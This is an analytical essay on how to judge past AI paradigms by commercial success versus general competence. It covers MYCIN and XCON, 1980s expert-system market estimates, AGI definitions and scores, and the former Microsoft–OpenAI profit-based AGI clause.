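# Commercial success and general intelligence as measures of past AI paradigms

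## Expert systems, generative AI and the forecasting question

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to one narrow kind of problem. Companies bought and built these programs during the 1980s. Today's much larger boom centres on generative AI, models trained on large bodies of data to produce text, code, images and actions. People forecasting where this boom will lead often look to the earlier one for guidance, but they disagree about what happened in it.

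One side holds that AI booms always fail. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, surveyed four decades of American AI and wrote that "the booms have always been followed by busts". The other side replies that expert systems made money. Its usual example is XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check and complete customers' computer orders. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reported hearing that XCON repaid its development cost every few months.

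Both sides are right about different things. Garvy discusses promises about what AI would become, and no expert system came near general competence, which is the ability to do most cognitive tasks at a human level, including tasks its designers didn't plan for. The XCON claim is about one company's savings on one task.

### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, each with a condition and an action. The inference engine is general-purpose code that compares the conditions with the facts of the case and carries out the action of any rule that matches. This separation lets developers add or correct a rule without rewriting the rest of the program. Before XCON, DEC had tried three times to automate its order configuration with conventional programming. Bobrow and colleagues blame those failures partly on knowledge that was buried in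 the code, where it was hard to change.

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University that advised physicians on treating blood infections and meningitis, shows the mechanism well. Three of its rules, in plain English, run roughly as follows:

- **Rule 36.** If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, at strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides.
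- **Rule 60.** If the organism is bacteroides, then recommend treatment.
- **Rule 145.** If the drug under consideration is cephalothin, clindamycin, erythromycin, lincomycin or vancomycin, and the patient has meningitis, then that drug is definitely not a candidate.

If the laboratory reports a gram-negative, rod-shaped, anaerobic organism, Rule 36 matches and MYCIN adds "bacteroides, 0.6" to the facts of the case. That fact satisfies the condition of Rule 60, so the program moves on to a recommendation. If the patient also has meningitis, Rule 145 removes five drugs from consideration. *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on MYCIN's design, also includes Rule 37, which matches instead of Rule 36 if the organism is aerobic. Rule 37 points to a different group of bacteria, the enterobacteriaceae, at strength 0.8. Strengths such as 0.6 and 0.8 are MYCIN's own measure of evidence,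 not probabilities.

Reasoning from data to conclusion in this way is called forward chaining. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that MYCIN mostly ran in the opposite direction, which is called backward chaining. The engine starts with the conclusion it has to settle, looks for rules that would settle it, and checks their conditions, prompting the doctor for any fact that no other rule can supply. The links between the rules are the same in both directions. Because the engine can list the rules it used, the doctor can see why the program reached its advice and decide whether to accept it.

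MYCIN did very well within its field. According to McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, it outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians, and matched specialists in bacterial disease. McCarthy, a computer scientist who had argued since 1958 that programs needed common sense, was interested in the limits of its knowledge. MYCIN had no rules for the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, because researchers came to understand the disease only after the MYCIN team had finished the program. When a user entered the name of any new bacterium, it returned only "unrecognized response". It could make a more dangerous error with a bacterium it recognised. If a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely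 die first, because cholera kills through diarrhoea and MYCIN had no rule about that.

McCarthy called this "brittle". MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It also could not fall back on deeper principles when its rules did not cover a case. Bobrow and colleagues class it as a "shallow" system because it linked symptoms to diseases by short chains of rules and contained no model of how a disease produces symptoms or how a treatment cures it.

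Developers could broaden an expert system's abilities only by writing more rules. The first XCON prototype, tested in 1980 under the name R1, had roughly 750 rules. The later product had about 3,500, after more than 50 person-years of work. Around 35 percent of the added rules covered new types of computer, and another 15 percent extended the system to tasks such as laying out cables. The additions made XCON better at configuring computers but would not have helped it with an unrelated task such as diagnosing a blood infection.

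This narrowness was deliberate. Bobrow and colleagues advised companies to pick routine tasks that took an expert an hour or two, and to avoid problems that depended on common sense, which they called a "tar pit". They thought such systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus. If so, the narrowness that kept expert systems far from general competence also helped make them profitable. High performance alone did not bring in money. MYCIN scored well, but as of 1984 it had never gone into production use.

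### How large language models differ

A large language model, the best-known type of generative AI, has no knowledge base of hand-written rules. Its developers feed it a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which word comes next. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of the method, explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that this works for text because the number of possible words is finite, so the model can give each one a probability. People then rate the model's answers, and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Specialists still contribute, but they write example answers, whereas the specialists of the 1980s supplied rules. The resulting models are much broader than expert systems and much harder to inspect. In *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the two booms, Senator (2026) points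 out that knowledge from the internet is extensive but uncurated and sometimes wrong, and that people can hardly read it out of the weights.

The two products also reach customers differently. Many companies that sold software for building expert systems offered what Senator calls "empty generic shells", inference engines with no rules in them. The buyer then had to find experts, interview them and write the rules, and this work was the major cost. The seller of a language model pays for the knowledge in advance. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, according to Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*. The seller can then offer the same model to a law firm, a programmer and a schoolchild, by subscription or metered use, and customers can try it on jobs the seller never planned for.

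Researchers disagree about whether such breadth amounts to general competence or leads to it. LeCun thinks it does not. He argued in an April 2026 lecture that human-like intelligence will need a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). One reason he gives, in his conversation with Manyika, is that developers can tune a model on common questions, but it may fail on something very basic in the long tail of uncommon ones. This is much like McCarthy's complaint about MYCIN. However, it applies to pure language models, and LeCun accepts that systems which generate many candidate answers and search among them are no longer pure language models.

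### AI paradigms since 1956

A paradigm here is a family of AI methods that dominated research or investment for a period. The dates in the table are approximate, and the table follows Senator's short history.

| Period | Dominant methods | What came of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to mid-1970s | Logic: programs that reasoned from formal statements | Logic could not capture the richness of real problems, and funders lost patience |
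| 1980 to late 1980s | Expert systems | High costs, brittleness and competition from cheaper general-purpose computers ended the boom |
| Late 1980s to 1990s | Case-based reasoning (solving a problem by adapting a similar past one), then statistical learning | Researchers turned from writing knowledge by hand to learning it from data |
| 2000s | Data mining and machine learning on large data sets | Wide use in web search, recommendations and fraud detection |
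| 2012 to today | Deep learning; after 2017, large language models | Still under way |

Expert systems grew out of laboratory work in the 1960s and 1970s and boomed in the 1980s. Senator cites estimates that investment had reached around $1 billion a year by 1985. Governments also invested, Japan through its Fifth Generation project and the United States through its Strategic Computing Initiative. The decline began before the decade ended.

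The current boom is far larger by any measure. Senator made a simple count of paper titles at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue in the field. Eight titles included "expert" or "expert system" in 1980. Large language models appeared in one title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

Historians count AI's booms and busts differently. Garvy, following the Japanese developer Yutaka Matsuo, counts two completed booms between 1956 and 1996 and a third now in progress. Senator likewise describes two "AI winters", periods when money and interest dried up, from the mid-1970s to 1980 and from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, rejects the first winter, arguing that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s and that the only real winter was the two-decade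 slump after expert systems.

The disagreement matters for forecasting. The claim that busts always follow booms rests on at most two cases, and perhaps only one. It also leaves out the machine learning of the 2000s, which spread through large internet companies without a comparable boom or crash.

### Transformative AI, reference classes and base rates

The forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term refers to AI's consequences, whereas general competence refers to its abilities, and either could occur without the other. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky focused on one route, systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of something close to that at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060.

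LeCun objects to the word "general" in such discussions because, he argues, human intelligence is itself specialised; a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. His objection barely affects the definition of general competence used here, which covers the range of tasks that people can do, not every conceivable task.

One way to judge a forecast like Karnofsky's is to ask how often similar things have happened before. The past cases chosen for comparison are the reference class, and the share of them that had the outcome in question is the base rate. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who announces that her startup will be the next Google. There may be millions of startups, and almost none become anything like Google, so the starting estimate should be very low, however good her pitch. It should rise only with evidence that her company differs from the rest.

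That estimate depends on the choice of reference class and the definition of success. A narrower class, such as startups that already have a hundred million users, would give a higher figure. Defining success as staying in business for five years would give the same startups a far higher base rate, but that rate would not help predict whether the founder has the next Google.

The same choices arise with AI. If past paradigms are the reference class and transformative AI is the outcome, the base rate so far is zero. This reasoning underlies an objection Karnofsky often hears, that "AI has been overhyped many times in the past" and new forecasts deserve the same disbelief. In reply, he cites Open Philanthropy's review of past predictions, which found that hopes for human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, while the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow products.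 If so, expert systems may be a poor example of a failed attempt at transformative AI, because few people were attempting it. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and disclosed that he was relying on its research. The claim about the 1980s needs checking against what the builders of expert systems said at the time.

A forecaster has to answer three questions before using the 1980s as evidence about the present. How much did each boom earn, and did the gains go to the companies selling AI or to the companies using it? How close did each technology come to general competence? Which of these two records should count? The third question is the hardest, because the answer determines whether the decade of expert systems counts in the base rate as a success, as a failure or, if Karnofsky is right about its aims, perhaps not at all.

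## Two meanings of failure

Whether expert systems failed depends on whether failure means commercial failure or a lack of general competence. Commercial success means sustained revenue for sellers or sustained net savings for users. A forecaster needs separate tests for commercial success and general competence, and each must be one that a real system could pass or fail. Without such tests, people who think expert systems failed and people who think they succeeded can both keep their views whatever the evidence.

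### Commercial success

The word "sustained" in the commercial definition is vague. Five years is a reasonable minimum. Almost anything can sell for a year or two during a boom, and a much longer minimum would count products as failures even if they worked well until something better replaced them. The five-year figure is a convention, and a ten-year minimum would produce more failures.

The seller, the user and the system itself can each pass or fail:

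- **The seller's revenue and survival.** The seller passes if customers are still paying for the product five years after it went on sale, and if those payments can keep the seller in business without new money from investors.
- **The user's net savings.** The user passes if, over five years, the work costs less with the system than with the best alternative, after counting everything the user spent on it.
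- **The system's working life.** The system passes if people still rely on it for routine work five years after they began to.

To apply the user's test, suppose a bank spends $1 million a year checking loan applications, and an expert system would cut that to $600,000. Over five years the bank saves $2 million before costs. It pays $100,000 for the software, $1.2 million for staff to interview its loan experts and write the rules, and $200,000 a year to keep the rules up to date. These costs total $2.3 million, so the bank loses $300,000. If upkeep cost only $100,000 a year, the bank would gain $200,000. The figures are invented, but they follow Senator's observation that the major cost for buyers of an empty shell was filling it with rules.

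The vendor receives the same $100,000 whether or not the customer profits. Software sales can therefore grow for several years while most customers lose money, because customers need time to find out. A company can also save money with a system it never sells, as DEC could by running XCON on its own orders. How long a system stays in use may not match either the vendor's success or the customer's profit. The bank might keep using its system long after the vendor closes, or drop a profitable one because it no longer makes that kind of loan.

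Today's largest AI companies have not yet passed the seller's test. OpenAI had paying customers in 2024, but heise online's *General artificial intelligence* put OpenAI's expected loss for that year at around $5 billion. ChatGPT has been on sale for less than five years, so these companies could still pass or fail.

### General competence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could do most of the cognitive tasks people do. In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) contrasted such a system with AlphaGo, a program that had performed extremely well, but only at board games. A general system, in McPherson's account, can handle a huge number of domains, even ones that were unknown when its developers created it.

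*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed test available. It defines AGI as an AI that does at least as well as a well-educated adult across the same range of mental abilities. The test covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence, and is adapted from the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

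GPT-5's total combines very uneven scores. It had full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge, 7 for solving unfamiliar problems, 4 for working memory and 0 for storing new information long-term. With a pass mark of 50 percent, GPT-5 would have counted as generally competent even though it could not reliably learn anything new from experience. A fairer reading of "most cognitive tasks" is that a system must reach the adult standard on at least six of the ten abilities. GPT-5 reached it on two, so it fails. These scores date from October 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so they do not show how a current model would do.

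The test should also include some tasks that outsiders choose after the developers have finished the system. Otherwise, a high score might reflect how much practice the system had on similar questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the computer scientist François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. MYCIN would fail both parts of the test, because it had no abilities outside its area of medicine and could not handle a newly discovered bacterium even within it.

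This pass mark is lower than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who require all ten abilities. It is close to the fourth level on the five-level scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A system at that level can work successfully in most human cognitive domains, and one at the fifth level can do so in all of them. Neither source requires physical skills.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) shares LeCun's objection to the word "general" and adds that the word "cognitive" leaves out physical tasks such as walking. It favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Learning speed is different from competence, however, because a system that learned slowly but already knew most of what people know would rank low on speed and high on competence.

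People can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under only one of five families of definition, the one based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing and learning efficiency. The result was undetermined under definitions based on economic value, which require evidence that the systems are replacing human labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and acknowledges that others would have to repeat it.

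### Performance, promises and influence

Both senses of success are easy to confuse with technical performance on the intended task. MYCIN matched specialists at recommending treatment, but it failed in both senses because it never reached production and could do nothing else.

Whether the builders kept their promises to funders is a separate question, because the answer depends on what they promised. Suppose two teams build the same order-checking program, which cuts costs but can't reason like a person. If one team promised investors lower costs and the other promised human-like reasoning, only the first kept its promise. Garvy's history of busts is largely about promises of the second kind. A record of broken promises is a good reason to distrust the next promise, but a forecaster can learn little from it about what the programs earned or could do.

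Failure can influence later research as easily as success can. McCarthy used MYCIN's mistakes to argue that programs need common sense. If researchers learned from that argument, then MYCIN influenced research even though it had no customers. Counting influence as success would also make failure hard to find, since researchers learn something from almost any large research programme, if only what to avoid.

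### Sold or not, general or not

In the table, "sold" means that the system passes the seller's test, and "general" means that it passes the test of general competence.

| | Sold | Not sold |
|---|---|---|
| **Not general** | Web search advertising; the spreadsheet | Deep Blue; AlphaFold; MYCIN |
| **General** | No agreed case; some people place today's large language models here | No known case |

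A search engine finds pages and leaves the searcher to do the rest of the task, so web search advertising is less broad than the variety of searches suggests. The revenue comes from advertisers, whose payments depend heavily on how many people search and what those people might buy, and only indirectly on how capable the software is.

To pass the general-competence test, a system has to do the task itself, given the sort of instructions one would give a person. A spreadsheet does not pass, because the user has to work out how to turn each job into formulas. This is true even though people use spreadsheets for budgets, rotas and laboratory results, including many jobs their designers never thought of. An expert-system shell can also be used for many subjects, such as loans or diseases, but it does not pass either, because a person must write the rules.

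Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was superb at chess but could do nothing else. IBM presumably gained publicity, which may have helped it sell other machines. If those sales counted as revenue from Deep Blue, nearly every famous demonstration would be a commercial success, so the seller's test should count only payments for the system itself or for a service that depends on it.

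AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is hard to classify on both sides of the table. Scientists can look up its predictions for free, so little of its value appears as sales, although a laboratory that avoids months of experiments may save a great deal. Like XCON, it could pass the user's test and still belong in the "not sold" column. AlphaFold can also predict the shape of a protein that nobody had studied when its developers trained it, but this does not meet the requirement for unplanned tasks, because a new protein is only a new case of the same task. General competence would require a new kind of task, such as drafting the laboratory's grant application.

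The bottom row has no agreed entries. Large language models are the strongest candidates for "sold and general", but Aguilera Briones found that whether they belong there depends on the test. The remaining cell might only look empty, because a laboratory could be keeping a general system secret.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose a program planned freight for every shipping company in the world and earned its owner $300 billion a year. If it saved its customers money and nobody wanted to switch it off, it would pass all three commercial tests. But if it did nothing when asked to summarise a letter, and could do little else besides plan freight, it would fail the test of general competence on all or nearly all of the ten abilities, however much it earned.

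A program that only plans freight could earn a great deal without doing a large share of the world's work, if its market is large and it has no serious competitor. A harder case is a thousand such programs, each better than people at a single job. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the wording is plural, the thousand programs might satisfy it together, although none could learn another's job. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that this definition, unlike many others, does not explicitly emphasise generality. The thousand programs could even transform the economy, which is one reason to distinguish transformative AI from general competence.

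A laboratory could build a system equal to a well-educated adult on all ten abilities, then lock it away because its directors judged it too dangerous to release. The system would have no customers, save nobody any money and never go into service, so it would fail every commercial test despite passing the general one. A forecaster who looked only at revenue would count it as another failed AI project, even though building it would be the most important event in the field's history.

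The laboratory might also hold the system back because it costs too much to run, perhaps $5,000 an hour. Some definitions would then not count it as human-level. Aguilera Briones cites a survey of experts that defined high-level machine intelligence as machines doing every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. Under that definition, a fall in the price of electricity or chips could turn the same system from a failure into a success. Requiring machines to be cheaper makes sense for predicting when employers will replace workers, but it makes the definition partly commercial.

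### The Microsoft–OpenAI profit definition

OpenAI and Microsoft once used a profit figure as a measure of AGI in a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces changes in OpenAI's published statements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too loose to determine when that had happened.

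In December 2024 the technology news outlet The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement.

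Other outlets relayed the report differently. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate returns of around $100 billion. heise online mentioned only profit and treated the threshold as money OpenAI would actually have to make. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, reported that the companies added a category called "sufficient AGI" in 2023, with a threshold of roughly $92 billion, and that a system only had to be judged capable of earning it. The wording Willison quotes supports Landymore on the capability requirement. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so if it had to actually earn the money, AGI could not have arrived for many years, whatever the systems could do.

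The figure came from the investors' maximum return, not from an estimate of what a generally competent system would earn. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in Elon Musk's court case against Microsoft and OpenAI, set a target of $92 billion, about seven times the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested by then. If Microsoft had invested half as much on the same terms, the threshold for AGI would presumably have been lower, even with the same technology. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) interprets the benchmark as a sign that the economic case for AGI rested less on proven capabilities than on "long-term financial speculation".

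The clause also gave the companies opposing interests, since OpenAI could loosen Microsoft's hold on its technology by declaring AGI. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI executives had discussed doing so by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. A system that excelled at one profession could then have triggered a clause about general intelligence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

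In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The announcement included no criteria for the panel and no profit figure. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but again did not publish the definition. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the panel would assess earnings or abilities.

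The clause ended on April 27, 2026. Microsoft announced that day that OpenAI's payments to it would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence through 2032 would no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) added that the expert panel had also been dropped.

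There was a real argument for a profit test. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that AGI can function as a legal and contractual mechanism, and a contract needs a condition that a court can check. Accountants can audit profits, whereas experts still disagree about what general intelligence is. But the reported wording lost most of that advantage because it referred to an ability to earn $100 billion in the future, which nobody can audit. Checking it would have required forecasting prices, costs and competition years ahead.

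Even an audited figure would be an unreliable measure of competence. The freight program would count as AGI, while the system locked in the laboratory would count only if somebody agreed that it could have earned the money. heise online raised the related possibility that Microsoft might one day put something equivalent to AGI into its products and be unable to call it that for financial reasons. If the contract required both conditions, as The Decoder reported, the freight program would no longer qualify, but a competent system with poor commercial prospects would still be excluded. Profit also depends on competition, so two companies with equally capable models could get opposite results because one had more rivals and had to charge less.

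Predicting commercial success from competence goes wrong in a similar way. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, and that it leaves out economically valuable specialised know-how. An employer might pay more for a program that knows tax law thoroughly than for one with a good memory and broad general knowledge. A model's score could also rise from 57 to 100 percent while its owner's revenue fell, if several competitors reached 100 percent in the same year and cut their prices.

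## What expert systems earned and who used them

Accounts of the 1980s boom often repeat the statement in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions of dollars in 1988. Paul Harmon, who edited a monthly newsletter for managers and developers of expert systems, gave much smaller figures for US tool vendors, the companies that sold software with which customers built their own expert systems. In *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), he put their income at $87.8 million for 1988 and $104.7 million for 1989.

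Even if "billions" means only $2 billion, the textbook figure for 1988 is more than twenty times Harmon's. The textbook total includes hundreds of companies, some of which made robots, vision systems or specialised computers, while Harmon counted only tools and the consulting that vendors sold with them. Neither figure includes the money that users saved.

### Market estimates during the boom

INPUT, which sold market research to software companies, estimated in *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) that vendors delivered about $65 million worth of AI applications in 1984 and would deliver $115 million worth in 1985. More than half of the 1985 total, $68 million, was for professional services. INPUT expected the market to grow about 50 percent a year, to $885 million by 1990. It counted expert systems, tools for building them, AI programming languages, programs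 that accepted typed English, and speech understanding. It left out robots and computer vision because it thought commercial vision products mostly used pattern matching, not AI methods.

INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), written for companies that might buy the technology, was more cautious. It warned that there were few practical applications and that the media, not users, were generating most of the excitement. It added that expert systems would be costly and that "they may not work, and you may not know it".

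Two years later the estimates were much larger and further apart. Butler Cox's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a report for clients of a London consultancy, compared figures from several research firms, including Gartner, Ovum and INPUT. Their estimates of 1986 spending on expert systems, excluding government investment, ranged from $400 million to $1 billion in the United States and from $80 million to $160 million in Europe. The highest US estimate was two and a half times the lowest, even though the year had already ended.

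### How Harmon reached his figures

Harmon described his method as "less than scientific". He asked vendors about their sales, customers and staff, talked to selected companies that used expert systems, and checked his notes and other people's estimates. He then combined the data and "massaged it until it seemed to be more or less consistent". He did not believe any specific number was correct, but he was confident in the overall picture. In earlier years, better information had usually shown his estimates to be a little high.

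The 1989 figures were harder to collect than earlier ones. Many vendors that had cooperated before were reluctant this time, partly because several had done worse that year than they expected. Vendors with poor sales had the most reason to withhold their figures, so the total may be too high.

Harmon's text and table also disagree on sales of mid-sized tools, which ran on personal computers and workstations and mostly cost $5,000 to $8,000. The text gives $23.5 million for 1988 and about $30 million for 1989. The table gives $22.5 million and $23.5 million for those years and projects $30 million for 1990. One set of figures appears to be shifted by a year. If the text is right, vendors' total income in 1989 was about $113 million, not $104.7 million.

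The consulting figures are inconsistent too, because Harmon added 30 percent to product sales in the table but recommended adding 35 to 40 percent in the text. Using the higher sales figure and the higher consulting rates gives a 1989 total of $117 million to $122 million. An arithmetic error in the table also puts the 1990 projection at $131.1 million instead of $141.1 million. None of these corrections brings the total close to $1 billion.

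Harmon disagreed more with Ovum, a British research firm whose figures he described as "about twice ours". He suspected that Ovum had overlooked vendors' discounts and site licences, which let a whole company use a tool for one payment. His publisher was handling enquiries about Ovum's $995 report, so he had little commercial reason to criticise it. Even if Ovum was right, the 1989 total was only about $210 million.

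### What each total includes

The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) put the North American market for expert systems in 1993 at about $350 million. Of this, $150 million was vendors' sales and licence fees, and about $30 million was ready-made systems and components inside other products. The remaining $171 million was the estimated value of systems that companies developed for themselves, which earned no revenue but may have saved those companies money.

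| Estimate | Year covered | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPUT | 1985 | $115 million | AI software and services, without robots or vision |
| Research firms compared by Butler Cox | 1986 | $400 million to $1 billion | US spending on expert systems |
| Russell and Norvig | 1988 | Billions | The whole AI industry, with robots, vision and specialised hardware |
| Cutter Information Corp. | 1989 | $104.7 million | US tool vendors' sales and consulting |
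| Commerce Department | 1993 | $350 million | North American expert systems, with in-house work |
| Commerce Department | 1993 | $900 million | All AI worldwide, with in-house work |

When in-house work is included, expert-system activity is more than twice the size of the vendors' market. If the 1993 proportions also held in 1988, Harmon's $87.8 million would correspond to about $200 million of activity. He also left out things such as programming languages, ready-made expert systems and the work of large consultancies. He assumed the consultancies earned more than $20 million between them.

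Hardware was probably the largest omission. The workstation maker Sun Microsystems claimed that about 5 percent of its revenue came from the AI market. By then its revenue was above $1 billion a year, so its AI sales would have been more than $50 million, about half the combined income of all the tool vendors. Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main AI programming language, still made up about a fifth of the hardware that companies used for expert systems, although sales were already falling. Hardware figures are the easiest to inflate, because a vendor can attribute the sale of a general-purpose workstation to AI even if the buyer uses it for an expert system only some of the time.

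Expert systems alone probably did not earn "billions," even counting hardware and in-house work. The Commerce Department estimated that the worldwide market for all AI was only about $900 million in 1993, after vendors' revenues had more than doubled in five years. Expert systems, neural networks, fuzzy logic and language systems made up $564 million of its roughly $600 million North American total, leaving little for robots or vision. The textbook claim could still be true of everything sold as AI, but forecasters should not use it as the revenue of expert systems.

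The Commerce figures support Harmon's estimate better than Ovum's. US vendors of all kinds of AI took in slightly over $200 million in 1993. If that was more than double their 1988 revenue, the 1988 total was about $100 million or less, close to Harmon's $87.8 million. The comparison is rough because the Commerce figure includes exports and other kinds of AI.

The forecasts were much too high. INPUT's forecast of $885 million for 1990 was nearly as large as the Commerce Department's estimate of the whole world market in 1993. Gill, who later traced what became of early expert systems, remarked that forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market and that the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller.

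### Revenue and losses at the tool vendors

The tool vendors were real businesses. Several of their founders met historians at a 2018 event recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Thomas Haigh, one of the historians, had expected to hear about start-ups that spent investors' money without building a proper business. He was surprised that most had found real customers and grown to between $10 million and $30 million in revenue.

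Early sales could be misleading. Brad Allen of Inference, which sold a tool called ART, recalled that the company was taking in $1 million a month soon after the product shipped. He called this an illusion, because the buyers were all early adopters and federal money had distorted the company's idea of its market. After trying the product, customers decided that it cost too much or that they would do the work themselves. If many customers moved from vendors' products to in-house work, the large in-house share in the 1993 figures partly reflects business that vendors lost.

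The vendors also struggled to make a profit. A Commerce Department survey found that a group of AI vendors lost about $11 million on revenue of more than $224 million between 1989 and 1992, and made a profit in only one of those four years. Four publicly traded vendors outside the survey did worse, losing $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993, or about 22 cents on every dollar. Their revenue averaged just under $20 million a year each, which agrees with Haigh's impression.

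No vendor became large. Harmon predicted that Aion, whose tool ran on both mainframes and personal computers, would be the most successful vendor of 1990, with sales of just over $30 million. In 1993 only one AI vendor had sales above $40 million, and none reached $50 million. The vendors' combined revenue rose for at least five years, but most of the evidence suggests that the typical vendor could not have survived on customers' payments alone, so it would fail the seller's test.

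### XCON at Digital Equipment

DEC's customers had to order every cable, connection and piece of software for a VAX computer separately. Sales staff were not always technical experts, so a customer might receive a printer without the right driver or hardware without the right cables. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version of XCON for DEC in 1978 to prevent these errors. The program added any components missing from an order and produced a specification for a working machine.

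XCON went into use at a DEC plant in New Hampshire in 1980. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, which implies mistakes in about 1,600 to 4,000 of them. DEC added the companion programs XSEL, which helped sales staff choose a suitable configuration, and XSITE, which helped plan the room where the computer would stand.

New products forced DEC to keep changing XCON's rules. There were about 6,200 rules by 1987, half of which changed every year, and 10,129 by 1989. An estimate of XCON's value therefore has to include the cost of a permanent team of developers as well as the original cost.

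The two usual estimates of XCON's savings for DEC are $25 million and $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, published around 1987, gave the lower figure without saying who calculated it. Russell and Norvig give the higher one as an estimate for 1986, and the passage quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past AI forecasts doesn't say who made it either. Barker, O'Connor and colleagues, writing about DEC's configuration systems in 1989, put the savings at tens of millions of dollars a year.

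DEC is the most likely source of all these numbers, because only DEC had the records. It also had a reason to estimate high, since it sold computers to companies that were building expert systems. The estimates may not cover the same programs, as the $40 million estimate could include savings from XSEL. DEC could count the free parts it no longer had to send to customers and the hours it saved in assembly, but the value of more satisfied customers was largely a guess.

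XCON probably passed the user's test anyway. If each person-year cost $150,000, the 50 person-years of development cost $7.5 million, less than four months of savings at the lower estimate. That fits the payback time Bobrow and colleagues had heard, although their informant may have relied on the same DEC figures.

XCON saved DEC more than it cost, even with upkeep included. If half of its 6,200 rules changed each year and a developer could revise only one rule per working day, DEC would have needed about 14 developers, at a cost of roughly $2 million a year. Development and upkeep would then have cost about $17.5 million over five years. Savings of $5 million a year, a fifth of the lower estimate, would have covered that. XCON was still in use nine years after it started, so it also passed the working-life test.

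Even the lower estimate of XCON's savings equals about a quarter of what all US tool vendors earned in 1989, and the higher one is well over a third. None of this money appears in Harmon's total, so vendors' revenue is a poor measure of how much expert systems were worth to the companies that used them.

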